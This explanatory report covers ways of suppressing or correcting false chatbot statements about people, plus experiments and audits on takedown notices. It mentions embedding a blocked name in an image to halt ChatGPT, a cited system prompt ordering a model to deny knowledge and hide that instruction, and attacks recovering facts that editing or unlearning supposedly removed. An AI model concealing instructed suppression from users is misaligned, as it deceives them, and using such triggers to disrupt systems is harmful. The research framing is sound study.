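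OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Mind Matters, OpenAI used internal privacy tools and said ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. By 3 December, ChatGPT no longer blocked Mayer's name. Entrepreneur found that it now responded that the name could refer to several people and asked for more context, but still produced an error for the other five names. A commenter in the forum thread *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* pointed out that such a block is itself revealing, because an error at one name suggests that the person has asked for something to be hidden.

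### What the filter blocked and what it missed

The filter matched exact spellings. IFLScience's *ChatGPT Won't Say The Name David Mayer* reports that "David Meyer" went through. A filter like this works in any language that spells the name the same way, but it would miss the name in Cyrillic or Chinese characters unless someone added those spellings too. The filter also covered only ChatGPT. The names caused no error in OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build the same models into their own software, so users of those products could still have received the false statement.

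The damage to true information was total. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, complains that OpenAI never contacted him and simply erased him, on the logic that there can be no false story about someone whom the chatbot does not discuss. His work as a legal scholar disappeared from ChatGPT together with the accusation. (In a GDPR complaint over a wrong birth date, OpenAI had replied that it could not block that one fact alone.)

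The block also affected other people named David Mayer, of whom there may be hundreds or thousands. A teacher with a David Mayer in class could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. In the forum thread, a question about another man's aliases triggered the error. One David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023, had already faced travel restrictions because a Chechen on a terrorist watch list had used his name. Techdirt considers the historian a likely reason for the block, but no evidence links him to it.

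The filter also let outsiders interrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in faint lettering on a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. A website could have kept ChatGPT from processing its pages by including a blocked name.

In the invented case, a filter on "Peter Brown" would end every answer about the caretaker, the builder and everyone else with that name. It would still let through an answer about "P. Brown, a caretaker in York". The filter's one clear advantage is that the provider can keep the list after replacing the model, because the two are separate.

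### Instructions and output checks

A system prompt is text that the provider places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. *Cortex* (2026) uses one as a comparison for methods that remove knowledge from a model. The prompt lists ten people, including Stephen King, Warren Buffett and Prince Harry, and instructs the small model Qwen3-4B-Thinking to answer that it has no information on them and never to reveal that it has been told to do so. If a provider copied this secrecy instruction, users would not see the kind of error that led them to ChatGPT's filter, and outsiders would lose their best clue that someone had suppressed information.

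An instruction can be much narrower than a name filter. For the caretaker, it could state that he has no convictions and that the builder is someone else. But each instruction adds text for the model to process, so a long list would need a program that inserts only the instructions relevant to the question. The model also may not follow an instruction every time.

In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested how well instructions and seven other takedown methods work. Their results are too old to be a guide to current models, but they remain useful because they compare so many methods in one experiment. The researchers trained Llama2-7B-chat, a small open model from Meta, further on CNN articles until it had memorised parts of them. For each of 1,000 examples, they gave the model the opening of an article and compared its continuation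 with the original, using eight measures of similarity. To see what else had changed, they asked it factual questions about the blocked articles and about others that nobody had asked to block.

The "win rate" in the table is the chance that a measure produced text less similar to the original than another randomly chosen measure did, so a win rate of 54% does not mean that copying fell by 54%. The F1 score measures how much the words in the model's answers overlap with those in the correct answers, on a scale of 0 to 100.

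| Measure | Win rate against copying (%) | Facts from blocked articles (F1) | Facts from other articles (F1) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 1.00 |
| System prompt | 54.1 | 33.4 | 33.0 | 1.00 |
| Random noise in token choice | 28.9 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| MemFree (blocks listed word sequences) | 24.8 | 36.2 | 37.9 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD (subtracts the blocked text's influence) | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 0.53 |
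| Unlearning, gradient ascent | 30.3 | 26.9 | 25.8 | 1.00 |
| Unlearning, gradient difference | 64.1 | 16.9 | 16.2 | 1.00 |
| Unlearning, KL minimisation | 61.4 | 16.9 | 15.9 | 1.00 |
| Unlearning, preference optimisation | 66.2 | 28.3 | 24.7 | 1.00 |

The system prompt worked well for a measure that takes so little effort, but the models still output some long copied passages. Its effect also depended on the model. When the researchers supplied the blocked news articles as retrieved pages, the same kind of instruction raised the win rate from 25.4% to 59.1% in the small model, but only from 15.9% to 28.4% in Llama2-70B-chat, which is ten times larger.

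MemFree checks at each step whether the next token would complete a word sequence on the blocklist and, if so, uses the next most probable token. The altered text often differed from the original by only a misspelling or an extra space, which was enough to get past the check. R-CAD finds the blocked passage that matches the question and lowers the probability of the tokens that passage makes more likely. This requires running the model twice, which is why it is slower. It scored the same on facts as the model with no measure, but only because the factual questions did not trigger it. When Wei and colleagues forced it to trigger, the F1 score for the blocked articles fell to 5.7.

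Copyright protects an author's wording but not the facts, so a good copyright measure would stop a model from copying the wording while still letting it give the facts. The caretaker needs the model to stop making a particular claim, however it is worded. A program that blocks "convicted of fraud" would let through "served a sentence for cheating his customers", so matching word sequences suits his case even less than copyright.

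A second model could instead check whether each finished answer makes a listed allegation against a listed person. This output classifier is the closest match to the filter Volokh has in mind. It can recognise rewordings and, with suitable training, translations. It would also need the question as input, because "Peter Brown was convicted of fraud in 2016" is true in an answer about the builder but false in one about the caretaker.

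Wei and colleagues did not test an output classifier, but one could block mostly harmless answers when the false claim is rare. Suppose 100,000 answers a year mention someone named Peter Brown and 100 of them contain the false claim. A classifier that catches 95% of the false claims and wrongly flags 1% of the other answers would block 95 false answers and 999 harmless ones. That is still a large improvement on a name filter, which would block all 100,000.

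### Supplying a corrected source

For systems that search before they answer, a provider can write a short verified note that the search step retrieves whenever a particular name comes up. The note might read: "The Peter Brown convicted of fraud in 2016 is a builder in Cardiff. The school caretaker in York has no convictions." Unlike a name filter, this note keeps the true facts about both men available.

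Some experimental evidence supports putting corrections in the text that the model reads. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) used a test of 5,000 factual changes to check whether each one carried over to related facts. For instance, if a person's country of birth changes, the language they probably spoke as a child should change too. Stating the new fact in the prompt scored better than the methods that altered the model's parameters.

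A note still works after a change of model, since it is stored in a separate database, and a multilingual model can use it in most of its languages. But it has no effect when the system answers without searching or when the search fails to find it. It also has a drawback for the caretaker, because a user who only wanted to know where he works may now read that someone confused him with a fraudster.

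Somebody has to establish that the note is true. OpenAI asks requesters for proof of identity, links to the relevant chats and detailed reasons with supporting evidence. It judges accuracy from what they send and acknowledges that it cannot investigate disputed facts independently. The caretaker could perhaps send a certificate showing that he has no criminal record. But the procedure offers to remove information from ChatGPT's answers, not to add a correct statement.

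### Editing one fact inside the model

Model editing changes a model's parameters. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard method, which starts by finding where a model stores a fact. The researchers ran a model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and recorded its internal signals. They ran it again with random noise added to the subject's name, so that the model no longer gave the right answer. Then they restored the recorded signals piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. The important signals were mostly in the feed-forward components of the middle layers, at the last token of the name.

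The edit treats part of one such layer, a matrix W, as a lookup table. A vector k, the key, represents the subject, and multiplying it by W gives a vector v, the value, which carries facts about the subject. The method then takes three steps:

1. Run the model on several short texts that end in the name and average the resulting keys. Call the average k\*.
2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model produce the new fact, with a penalty for changing its general description of the subject.
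3. Change W so that k\* now returns v\*, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

The new matrix is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it makes the change smaller in directions that many other subjects use. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the edited weights now store the new fact.

In tests on GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, editing made the new answer more probable than the old one in every case with the original wording and in 96.4% of cases with a paraphrase. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the correct answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases after the edit, compared with 78.1% before.

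Later tests under more realistic conditions gave much worse results than these. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found a success rate of 38.5% where earlier work had reported over 96%. The rates differed mainly because the earlier tests fed the model the correct answer token by token, so one mistake could not spoil the rest. The researchers also made edits one after another, as a provider handling complaints would have to, and the methods failed badly after only 1,000 edits. Even a small share of the correction requests that OpenAI receives in a year would be more than the methods could handle.

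The key depends heavily on the name, which is another problem for the caretaker. Two men called Peter Brown will have similar keys, so an edit for one is likely to affect the other. This is an inference from how the method works, but it suggests that editing is least precise for people with common names. The method also replaces one fact with another, such as Seattle with Paris, and "no conviction" is an awkward replacement. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by editing towards an uncertain or empty answer. But its method is designed to remove everything the model holds about a person, with Jackie Chan as the example, which would include true facts about the caretaker.

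An edit also applies only to one set of parameters, so when the provider trains a new model, it has to find the fact and make the edit again.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain text. The developer assembles a "forget set" of text to remove and a "retain set" of text whose effects should stay, then trains the model further. The simplest version, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the model less likely to produce the forget set. Other versions add a second objective to preserve the effects of the retain set.

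In the test by Wei and colleagues, three of the four unlearning methods reduced copying more than any other method tested, but all four damaged the model's knowledge. Scores for articles the model was not meant to forget fell about as far as scores for the blocked articles. *FAME* (2025), a multilingual test built on fictional actors, found that the apparently strong forgetting produced by gradient ascent in a one-billion-parameter model was largely artificial, and concluded that the method was not viable on its own. A model can stop repeating a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime simply because it can no longer answer questions properly.

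Newer methods are more selective. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, start from how a model recites a memorised sentence. At each position, the model turns the preceding text into an internal representation, Z, and uses it to predict the next token, X. Reciting the sentence requires Z to carry information about X. Their method, PINT, trains the model to weaken this link in the forget set while keeping its representations of the retain set close to the original. The measure of the link, HSIC, is zero exactly when Z and X are independent. They prove that

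EM − EM⊥ ≤ C√HSIC(Z, X)

EM is the share of tokens in the forget set that the model predicts correctly, and EM⊥ is the share it would get right by guessing, as it often can with words like "was" and "a". C measures how complicated the model's predictions are as a function of Z. Driving HSIC towards zero therefore limits recitation to the level of guessing, as long as C doesn't grow enough to cancel the gain, which it never did in the experiments. Across eight settings with models of up to 7 billion parameters, PINT gave the best average balance between forgetting and usefulness.

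In one of their examples, the model has learned that a fictional author's father was a florist and the mother a game developer. After PINT, it no longer gives these occupations, but it can give others, such as actor and literature professor. This counts as success for privacy, because the real information is gone. It could be no help at all to someone complaining of a false statement, since the model may replace a false claim of fraud with a false claim of burglary.

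Staufer (2025) argues in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that before removing anything, a provider has to find out which facts about the person the model has learned well enough for someone to recover. *Confess What You Know* (2026) prompts the model for what it holds about a person and builds the forget set from its answers. In one example, the target fact was that a fictional author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community. After two simpler methods, the model still gave this fact with small changes in wording. When the researchers left out one part of their own method, the model gave a different, false attribute instead. Only the full method produced an answer that expressed uncertainty, which is what the caretaker would want. A single example cannot show how often this happens.

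A model can also infer a deleted fact from related ones. A model that no longer states the builder's conviction might still link him to a prison, a trial date and a group of cheated customers. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) presents a method that searches for such supporting facts and selects a small set to remove to block these inferences. In experiments on two models, this improved the balance between forgetting and general ability, but it means removing more true facts to suppress one statement.

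Removing more facts makes things worse for the caretaker. If the chatbot has confused him with the builder, the false statement comes from accurate reports about the builder, and unlearning them would remove true information about the builder's conviction. If the chatbot invented the story without a source, there is no training text to remove. The provider could put the false answers in the forget set, but that suppresses particular sentences without reducing the model's uncertainty about who he is.

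Unlearning can also interfere with a model's use of a corrected source. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) tested three unlearning methods on Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model. All three made the model worse at using the forgotten fact when the prompt supplied it again. Adding a training objective to preserve this ability during unlearning largely prevented the problem. But a provider that combined an ordinary unlearning method with a verified note might find that the model used the note less well.

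Unlearning can also fail across languages and after a model is compressed. Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn*, found that false information introduced in one language spread to a model's answers in others, and that unlearning with English text alone did not remove it. Removing it required unlearning in both English and the language in which it was introduced. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, studied models whose parameters are stored with less precision to make them cheaper to run. On average, the models showed 21% of the "forgotten" knowledge before compression to four bits and 83% after. Unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding erased many of the changes.

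### Training a new model

Researchers often judge unlearning by comparing the result with a model retrained without the unwanted text, because the retrained model has never seen that text. Retraining for each complaint is far too expensive, but a provider could keep a list of documents to leave out when it trains its next model.

This works for a false story with an identifiable source, such as the clickbait page with the invented quotation from Reuben Binns. It doesn't help the caretaker, for the same reason that unlearning doesn't. Removing pages about him could even make errors more likely. Kalai and colleagues show that models make more errors about facts that are rare in the training text, so deleting the few accurate pages about a private person may leave the model with little except his name. The next model will also learn from new web pages, some of which may quote the old chatbot's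 mistake.

### How to check that a correction has worked

A single clean answer to the original question is little evidence that the false statement is gone. If the statement used to appear in one answer in five, ten answers in a row would be free of it about 11% of the time even if the provider had changed nothing. After n clean answers in a row, the true rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, provided n is large and the answers are independent. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 clean answers. If 10,000 people a year ask about the caretaker and the rate is 1%, about 100 of them will still be falsely told that the caretaker has a conviction.

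That calculation holds only for questions like the ones in the sample. A proper check would vary the wording, the language and the details that identify the person. It would cover the chatbot with and without web search, and the API, because ChatGPT's name filter did not apply there. It would also include questions about the builder and about the caretaker's real job, because a system that produces nothing about any Peter Brown would pass every test for the false statement.

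Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, tested whether attacks could recover facts that editing had supposedly deleted from models. The attacks succeeded in 38% of cases, with success defined as the answer appearing in a short list of candidates. Some attacks read the model's internal signals, which an ordinary user of ChatGPT cannot do, so the figure is better evidence of whether the information is gone than of how often the public would see it.

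In a stricter statistical test, researchers add known random noise to some training examples, unlearn those examples, and then check whether the noise still correlates with the model's gradients, which show how training would adjust its parameters. Shkabrii and colleagues report that PINT was the only method they compared that made the noise undetectable while keeping the model nearly as useful as before. The test does not suit complaints because the noise must be added before training, so nobody can apply it to a false statement that turns up afterwards.

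The practical way to handle a real complaint is to save a set of test questions and rerun them after every change to the model, the system prompt or the search index. Whether a statement recurred after notice has already become an issue in libel suits. The set could start with the chat links that OpenAI asks for. But to run the tests, the provider has to keep a file that connects the caretaker's name with the fraud he did not commit.

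## Experiments with false and disputed takedown notices

When a provider grants a removal request, outsiders can rarely tell whether it should have, because they do not know if the complaint was true. A few researchers avoided this problem by writing the complaints themselves. They posted lawful material, or chose some already online, demanded its removal and recorded what the provider did.

### Mill and Multatuli

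In 2003, Christian Ahlert, Chris Marsden and Chester Yung of Oxford posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which was long out of copyright, on two websites, one hosted by a major British internet provider and the other by a major American provider. They then complained of infringement in the name of the nonexistent John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation. Ahlert (2004) reports in *How Liberty was lost on the internet* that the British provider took the page down almost immediately, while the American one replied with detailed questions.

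The American provider asked the foundation to declare its good faith in the form that section 512 prescribes. According to Ahlert's message *more on copyright takedown experiment* (2004), the researchers stopped after two email exchanges because continuing would have meant lying under penalty of perjury. The experiment therefore does not show what the provider would have done if they had sworn to the false statement. Ahlert believed that the provider was following a standard procedure and had not looked at the page.

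A test of two providers can show that a false complaint sometimes works, but not how often. It also cannot separate the effect of American law from the habits of one American company. Even if providers in both countries removed such pages half the time, the British page would come down and the American one would stay up in a quarter of all such tests. Later writers have sometimes overstated the result. Erickson and Kretschmer write in a review of the evidence that the material came down "in nearly all cases", when it came down in one case of two.

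The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom repeated the test in 2004 with ten providers (Nas, 2004, *The Multatuli Project*). The group posted an 1871 text by Multatuli, one of the best-known Dutch authors, on a page that gave the date and said the work was in the public domain. Posing as the "legal advisor" to an invented E.D. Dekkers society, the group then claimed the copyright from a Hotmail address.

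Seven of the ten providers removed the text. One did so within three hours and told its customer by phone that the infringement was "a fact". Another sent the complainant the customer's address, telephone number and year of birth, although the complainant had not asked for them.

Of the three providers that refused, only XS4ALL had evidently read the page. It had an attorney explain when the author had died. UPC distrusted the Hotmail address and asked for proof that the society existed. Freeler sent automatic replies and did nothing, so it would presumably have ignored a genuine complaint too.

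Bits of Freedom chose the ten providers by type of company, and the market has changed a great deal since 2004. Even if the ten had been a random sample, seven removals would fit a true rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%. The test is still relevant to AI statements because the invented customer never answered when a provider wrote to him. The 70% therefore measures what providers do when nobody defends the material, which is the normal situation with an AI statement. Nas expected that real customers would usually reply or take the page down themselves. One hosting company told the complainant that if the customer claimed to have permission, it could not decide the matter and the complainant should go to the police or to court.

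### What a sworn statement adds

Three of the Dutch providers had a formal questionnaire that asked complainants to identify themselves, describe the infringement and supply proof. Bits of Freedom completed two of these questionnaires with a false address and the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall, and added no new argument. Both providers gave their customer 48 hours to remove the page. XS4ALL was the only provider that checked the claim.

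The prospect of perjury stopped the Oxford testers, while a form did not stop the Dutch ones. This suggests that formal requirements deter false notices much better when they make lying risky than when they only make it tedious. The evidence is thin, since academics with careers to protect are probably easier to deter than a fraudster who wants an article removed. EFF (2020) argues that the American good-faith statement and the penalty for misrepresentation have not curbed abuse, and that services still take down virtually anything a notice identifies.

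An oath's effect also depends on what it covers. The oath in Section 512 covers only the claim to act for the copyright owner. The Oxford researchers would have sworn it falsely, because their foundation owned no copyright, but a real publisher could swear it truthfully while complaining about a lawful quotation from its own book.

A rule for AI statements could make the oath more useful by requiring the person complaining to swear that the statement is false. The caretaker in York could safely swear that he has no conviction, but the builder in Cardiff would be committing a crime if he swore the same to hide his. The provider would still need to know which of the two men had signed, since both are named Peter Brown.

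### Flawed notices in India

The third field test concerned India's 2011 rules rather than copyright law. The rules required internet companies to act within 36 hours on complaints about many kinds of content, including anything defamatory, "disparaging" or "relating to" gambling. For *Intermediary Liability in India*, Dara (2011) sent flawed notices to seven prominent companies, which he did not name, and six of them removed more than they should have. The flaws varied from one notice to the next and did not steadily get worse, although a list of over-removal studies from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society describes his requests as increasingly unreasonable.

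Two of the notices are fairly close to a complaint about an AI statement. Dara told a news site that one reader's comment about the movement for a separate state of Telangana was hateful, disparaging and defamatory. He did not explain how, or claim that it concerned him. About three days later, the site had removed all 15 comments under the article. He made the same complaint to another news site about two comments, including a mild one he had posted himself. Both disappeared after 12 days, and the site had not told him that it had removed his.

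Three search engines received complaints about the home pages of three gambling-related websites. One replied through its lawyers that the rules did not apply to search engines, but then removed every page of all three sites. The removed pages included some about games of skill such as chess, and an entire site that published only papers on the mathematics of gambling. Dara concedes that the other two sites might have been illegal gaming houses, so the right response was less certain here than with Mill or Multatuli. He also learned later that one search engine may have bought its results from another, in which case two of the six removals should count as one.

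Companies checked more carefully when their own business was at stake. A third news site deleted eight readers' comments about legalising gambling after a complaint about one of them, but it defended its own article on the subject as setting out views on a public issue. Only a shopping site refused outright. Dara had demanded that it stop selling a brand of nappies because they could cause a rash, and the site threatened to sue him. The removal inequality predicts this difference, since a shop loses more by removing a product than a newspaper does by deleting a comment.

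Dara complained to the third news site about a gambling advertisement and included a screenshot. The page loaded a different advertisement each time, so the site sent back a screenshot without a gambling advertisement and reported that it had found nothing. Neither side was lying, but the rules had no procedure for deciding which screenshot to accept. Complaints about chatbots face the same problem, because a chatbot can give a different answer each time it is asked.

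### A laboratory test of an outside judge

Fiala and Husovec later counted another field test, by Perel and Elkin-Koren in 2017, among those that found over-compliance. But tests that send only bad notices cannot show how well a provider tells them from good ones, or whether a different procedure would work better. Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, tested a different procedure in a laboratory, where they could control the conditions.

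The subjects were 148 students at Tilburg University, who played in pairs and were not told that the game related to takedown. One player stood for the provider and had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. Answering "yes" meant taking the material down, and "no" meant keeping it up. Half the mazes had a solution, so half the imaginary notices were valid. The other player, the creator, had 30 seconds to study the maze but did not have to answer.

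The creator and the provider each started every round with 10 tokens, worth 20 euro cents each. A takedown cost the creator 4 tokens, whether it was right or wrong, and cost the provider nothing. Each time the provider wrongly kept material up, its risk of losing everything earned in a set of five rounds rose by 10 percentage points. A provider who was guessing would be wrong half the time, so each decision to keep material up would cost it about 2.5 of the set's 50 tokens on average (0.5 × 10% × 50).

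The creator could pay 2 tokens for a counter-notice, but it had only a 25% chance of getting through. If it did, the provider could reconsider. This made silence the sensible choice. A creator who accepted a takedown ended the round with 6 tokens. One who objected had 8 if the provider restored the material and 4 otherwise, so even with a provider who always gave way, the average was

0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5

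Unlike this baseline, the other version let a creator whose counter-notice had failed pay 5 tokens to take the case to an outside dispute body, which was always right. If the creator won, the provider had to reverse its decision and pay the creator 8 tokens. That covered the 5-token fee and the 2-token counter-notice and left the creator 1 token ahead. A creator who lost got nothing back. The payment therefore worked like a deposit that the provider refunds if the challenge succeeds, although the players saw it as a fee. Fiala and Husovec think that calling it a deposit might encourage more challenges, but they did not test this.

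A creator who contested a takedown to the end now finished with 11 tokens after winning or −1 after losing, compared with 6 for staying silent. If the provider never backed down, contesting had a higher expected payoff than silence only for a creator who was more than 58% sure of being right, which discouraged hopeless cases.

The provider's expected costs also changed. Suppose the creator knows the answer and contests every wrong takedown. A blind takedown is wrong half the time, and in three out of four of those cases the counter-notice gets lost and the dispute body makes the provider pay 8 tokens. The average cost is 0.5 × 0.75 × 8 = 3 tokens, slightly more than the 2.5 for keeping the material up.

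All the students played 15 rounds of the baseline. About half then played 15 more, while the others switched to the version with the dispute body. The table compares these later rounds.

| | Baseline | With dispute body |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong takedowns, as a share of first decisions | 30% | 19% |
| Wrong decisions to keep, as a share of first decisions | 12% | 18% |
| Takedowns that the creator challenged with a counter-notice | 12% | 44% |
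| Correct final outcomes | 58% | 75% |
| Provider's average earnings per round (tokens) | 9.44 | 8.22 |
| Creator's average earnings per round (tokens) | 7.24 | 8.19 |

In the baseline, players learned the bad habits that critics attribute to real takedown systems. With practice, providers went from making mistakes in 28% of first decisions to 42%, and more of those mistakes were wrong takedowns. The share of takedowns that creators challenged fell from 20% to 12%.

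Creators used the dispute body in 90 of the 97 cases where they could, and won 58 times. With the dispute body in place, providers were less biased towards removal. They also made fewer wrong first decisions overall, but that difference could have been due to chance. They improved on easy mazes, where 74% of first decisions were correct, compared with 61% in the baseline, but not on hard mazes, where 55% were correct, compared with 56% in the baseline. The threat of being overruled seems to help only when the provider can find the answer in the time available.

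Most of the gain came from the dispute body's own rulings, which raised the share of correct outcomes from 64% to 75%. Fiala and Husovec made the body infallible, so we can't tell from the experiment how accurate a real one would be. The results do show that people will pay to use an appeal they trust, even when the fee is higher than the loss they are complaining about.

The 17-point gain also depends on the comparison. The group that got the dispute body had reached 70% correct outcomes in its first 15 rounds without it, and the rise to 75% was not statistically significant. Fiala and Husovec suggest that the two results differ because providers in the baseline get worse with experience. If so, the dispute body mostly prevented a decline. The European Commission nonetheless included a similar design, with fees refunded to users who win, in its proposal for the Digital Services Act, the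 EU's law on online platforms.

### When nobody wrote the statement

The improvement in this experiment depends on a creator who can object, and an AI statement has no creator. Without one, a blind takedown costs the provider nothing, as in the baseline, rather than 3 tokens. Even with a creator, Fiala and Husovec's model predicts that if neither player knows the right answer, the provider will always take the material down and the creator will never object, with or without a dispute body.

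The requester usually knows the most about an AI statement, so it would be natural to let requesters appeal when a provider refuses them, and the caretaker would benefit from that. But if only requesters could appeal, a provider would lose money for a wrong refusal and still not for a wrong removal. This kind of dispute body would increase the pressure to remove true statements, whereas the one in the laboratory reduced it.

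Somebody else would therefore have to bring the other half of the cases. Fiala and Husovec mention charities and other non-profit groups, to which users could cheaply refer disputes. An official auditor could also bring cases, but checking a small sample is a weak substitute for creators' own complaints. Fiala and Husovec's counts imply that creators won at the dispute body in a little over half of all wrong takedowns. An auditor who checked one granted request in a hundred would need to impose a penalty more than 50 times as large as the one providers pay when a creator wins, to cost them the same on average.

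It is also less clear what the dispute body would order. In the game, it reversed a yes-or-no decision. When a model invents a claim about a person, there may be no stored record to correct or delete, as *The Right Tool for the Job* (2026) points out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a company using a model should be able to trace every statement about a person to a source, or mark it as unsupported. That would help sort the disputes, since a provider that blocks an unsupported statement is less likely to be suppressing something true.

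### What a test on AI companies would look like

No published experiment that sends correction requests to AI companies and records how they respond has come to light so far.

Such a test would need real people, because OpenAI asks for proof of identity and would probably reject a request from an invented society with a Hotmail address. Researchers could recruit volunteers, document the facts about their lives, and question each chatbot repeatedly to find true and false statements about them. They would then randomly assign requests to four groups, covering true and false statements with and without supporting evidence. Comparing the groups would show whether a company can tell valid requests from invalid ones, and whether evidence affects its decisions.

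A fifth group should send no request, because companies update their chatbots and a researcher could otherwise mistake an ordinary update for a correction. Researchers should check the answers for at least three months, because the GDPR gives companies one month to respond and lets them take two more. Because answers vary, researchers would have to ask each question hundreds of times before and after the requests. Asking about other facts and about people with the same name would show whether companies removed more than they were asked to, as Dara saw when 15 comments disappeared instead of one.

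The earlier tests sent one or two complaints to each of several companies. A handful of companies now handle most questions put to chatbots, so a new test would have to send many requests to each. Researchers would need about 93 requests per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between removal rates of 70% and 50%. With four groups, that is more than 370 requests to a single company.

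The false complaints would be the hardest part of the test, because a volunteer who disputes a true statement is deceiving the company. Dara acknowledged that some institutions might consider his method unethical. If a company demanded a sworn statement, the test would have to stop there, as the Oxford test did. Companies could remove this problem by agreeing to the test in advance, without knowing which requests were part of it.

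## Error rates in archives of copyright notices

Experiments with invented complaints show how a provider responds to a false notice, but not what share of the notices it receives are false. The larger that share, the more damage a provider does by granting every request. To estimate it, researchers have taken real notices from the Lumen archive, examined the material identified in each one, and judged whether the sender had a valid claim.

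Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter published the first such audit in 2006. They read all 876 notices the archive had collected between January 2002 and August 2005. Nearly 10% did not meet the statute's requirements, and another 31% raised serious questions about the copyright claim itself, according to a summary in a later report by Urban and colleagues. Some of these notices targeted material that might have been fair use, and others claimed copyright in material that copyright law protects weakly or not at all.

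People wrote most of those notices by hand. Small internet businesses and makers of software and games sent most of the complaints about search results, while the film and music industries together sent only 3%. Erickson and Kretschmer point out that Google received 734 notices between March 2002 and August 2005. Seng (2021), in *Copyrighting Copywrongs*, counts more than 565 million separate removal requests to Google in the archive for 2015.

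### Automated requests to Google Web Search

Urban returned to the archive with Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield to study the notices from May to October 2013, when software was sending nearly all of them. A single notice can list hundreds of web addresses, so they counted each address as a separate request. The 288,675 notices contained 108,331,663 requests, of which 99.8% concerned Google Web Search. About 95% came from members of a Google programme that lets trusted senders submit complaints in bulk.

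The researchers drew a random sample of 1,826 requests. With a team of law students, they compared the work each sender claimed with the material at the address listed in the request. They found clear questions about the validity of 28.4% of the requests.

In 4.2% of the sample, the material was plainly not the work that the sender had named. The same rate across all 108 million requests would mean about 4.5 million such errors. The British record industry's trade association, BPI, complained about songs by Usher and gave the address of a film called "The House of Usher". An agent for HBO, looking for copies of the series "Girls", reported an episode of "New Girl". The software had apparently matched words in the titles. Other mistakes are harder to explain, such as a request about a television drama that led to an e-book in Dutch.

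Poor identification was more common than mismatch. In 10.6% of requests, the coders had trouble finding the material, usually because the address led to a page listing many works. One request on behalf of Microsoft gave the address of the 397th page of results from a search for its software. That page listed an episode of "Lost" and nothing by Microsoft. In at least 4.6% of requests, the sender did not identify any particular work. A further 7.3% targeted remixes, cover versions, ringtones and other material that might have been fair use.

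Some senders had evidently stopped checking their own lists. MarkMonitor, a large enforcement company, sent more than 57,000 requests about four file-sharing sites that had closed in 2012. These requests did no harm, since nothing was left at those addresses.

Many of the other mistakes probably did little harm to lawful speech either. More than two-thirds of the requests in the sample concerned torrent and file-search sites, where a request that names the wrong film will often target another pirated film. Urban and colleagues accept that some errors are of this kind, but they consider millions of mistakes too many to dismiss as a side effect of enforcement.

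### Requests from individuals to Google Image Search

Complaints about AI statements will mostly come from individuals. The main sample had too few requests from individuals to analyse, so Urban and colleagues drew a second random sample of 1,732 requests from the 33,409 that concerned Google Image Search. Nearly all of the identifiable senders were copyright claimants acting for themselves, mostly individuals and small businesses. They complained about social media posts, blogs and news sites much more often than senders in the main sample did.

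In this sample, 70.2% of the requests were questionable. One woman, whom the report calls Ella Miller, sent 52.9% of all the requests. She lived in Sweden and was involved in an online dispute about modelling photographs of her. Most of her requests pointed to forum threads and blog posts that she considered defamatory, harassing or threatening. None of her requests was a copyright complaint, so the coders marked them all as questionable. Excluding her requests, 36.8% were questionable.

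| Problem | Web Search and other services (%) | Image Search without Miller (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any problem | 28.4 | 36.8 |
| Material is plainly not the work named | 4.2 | Not given |
| Poor identification or another formal defect | 15.4 | 2.9 |
| Possible fair use | 7.3 | 11.6 |
| Subject matter unsuited to a copyright notice | 2.3 | 15.1 |
| Doubtful ownership | Not given | 6.1 |
| Probably out of copyright | Not given | 1.0 |

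The categories overlap, because a request can have several problems. Including Miller raises the share with unsuitable subject matter from 15.1% to 60%.

The software had mostly failed to identify works properly, while the individuals mostly had weak claims. Over half of the individuals' possible fair use cases concerned news sites. Another 6% of the requests concerned product photographs, typically on a competitor's site. In 6.1%, the sender appeared in the photograph, although the photographer normally owns the copyright. Excluding apparent self-portraits, the share was 5.6%.

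Miller's requests are the closest thing in either sample to complaints about AI statements, because she objected to what people had written about her. Her notices were invalid under copyright law, but the posts may still have been false, which the coders had no reason to check. Others also used the copyright form this way. Of the requests she did not send, 6.1% raised privacy concerns, 1.5% alleged defamation, and 1.3% complained of impersonation or harassment. A contest mechanism for AI statements would accept complaints of this type, and its staff, unlike the coders, would have to decide whether the statements were true.

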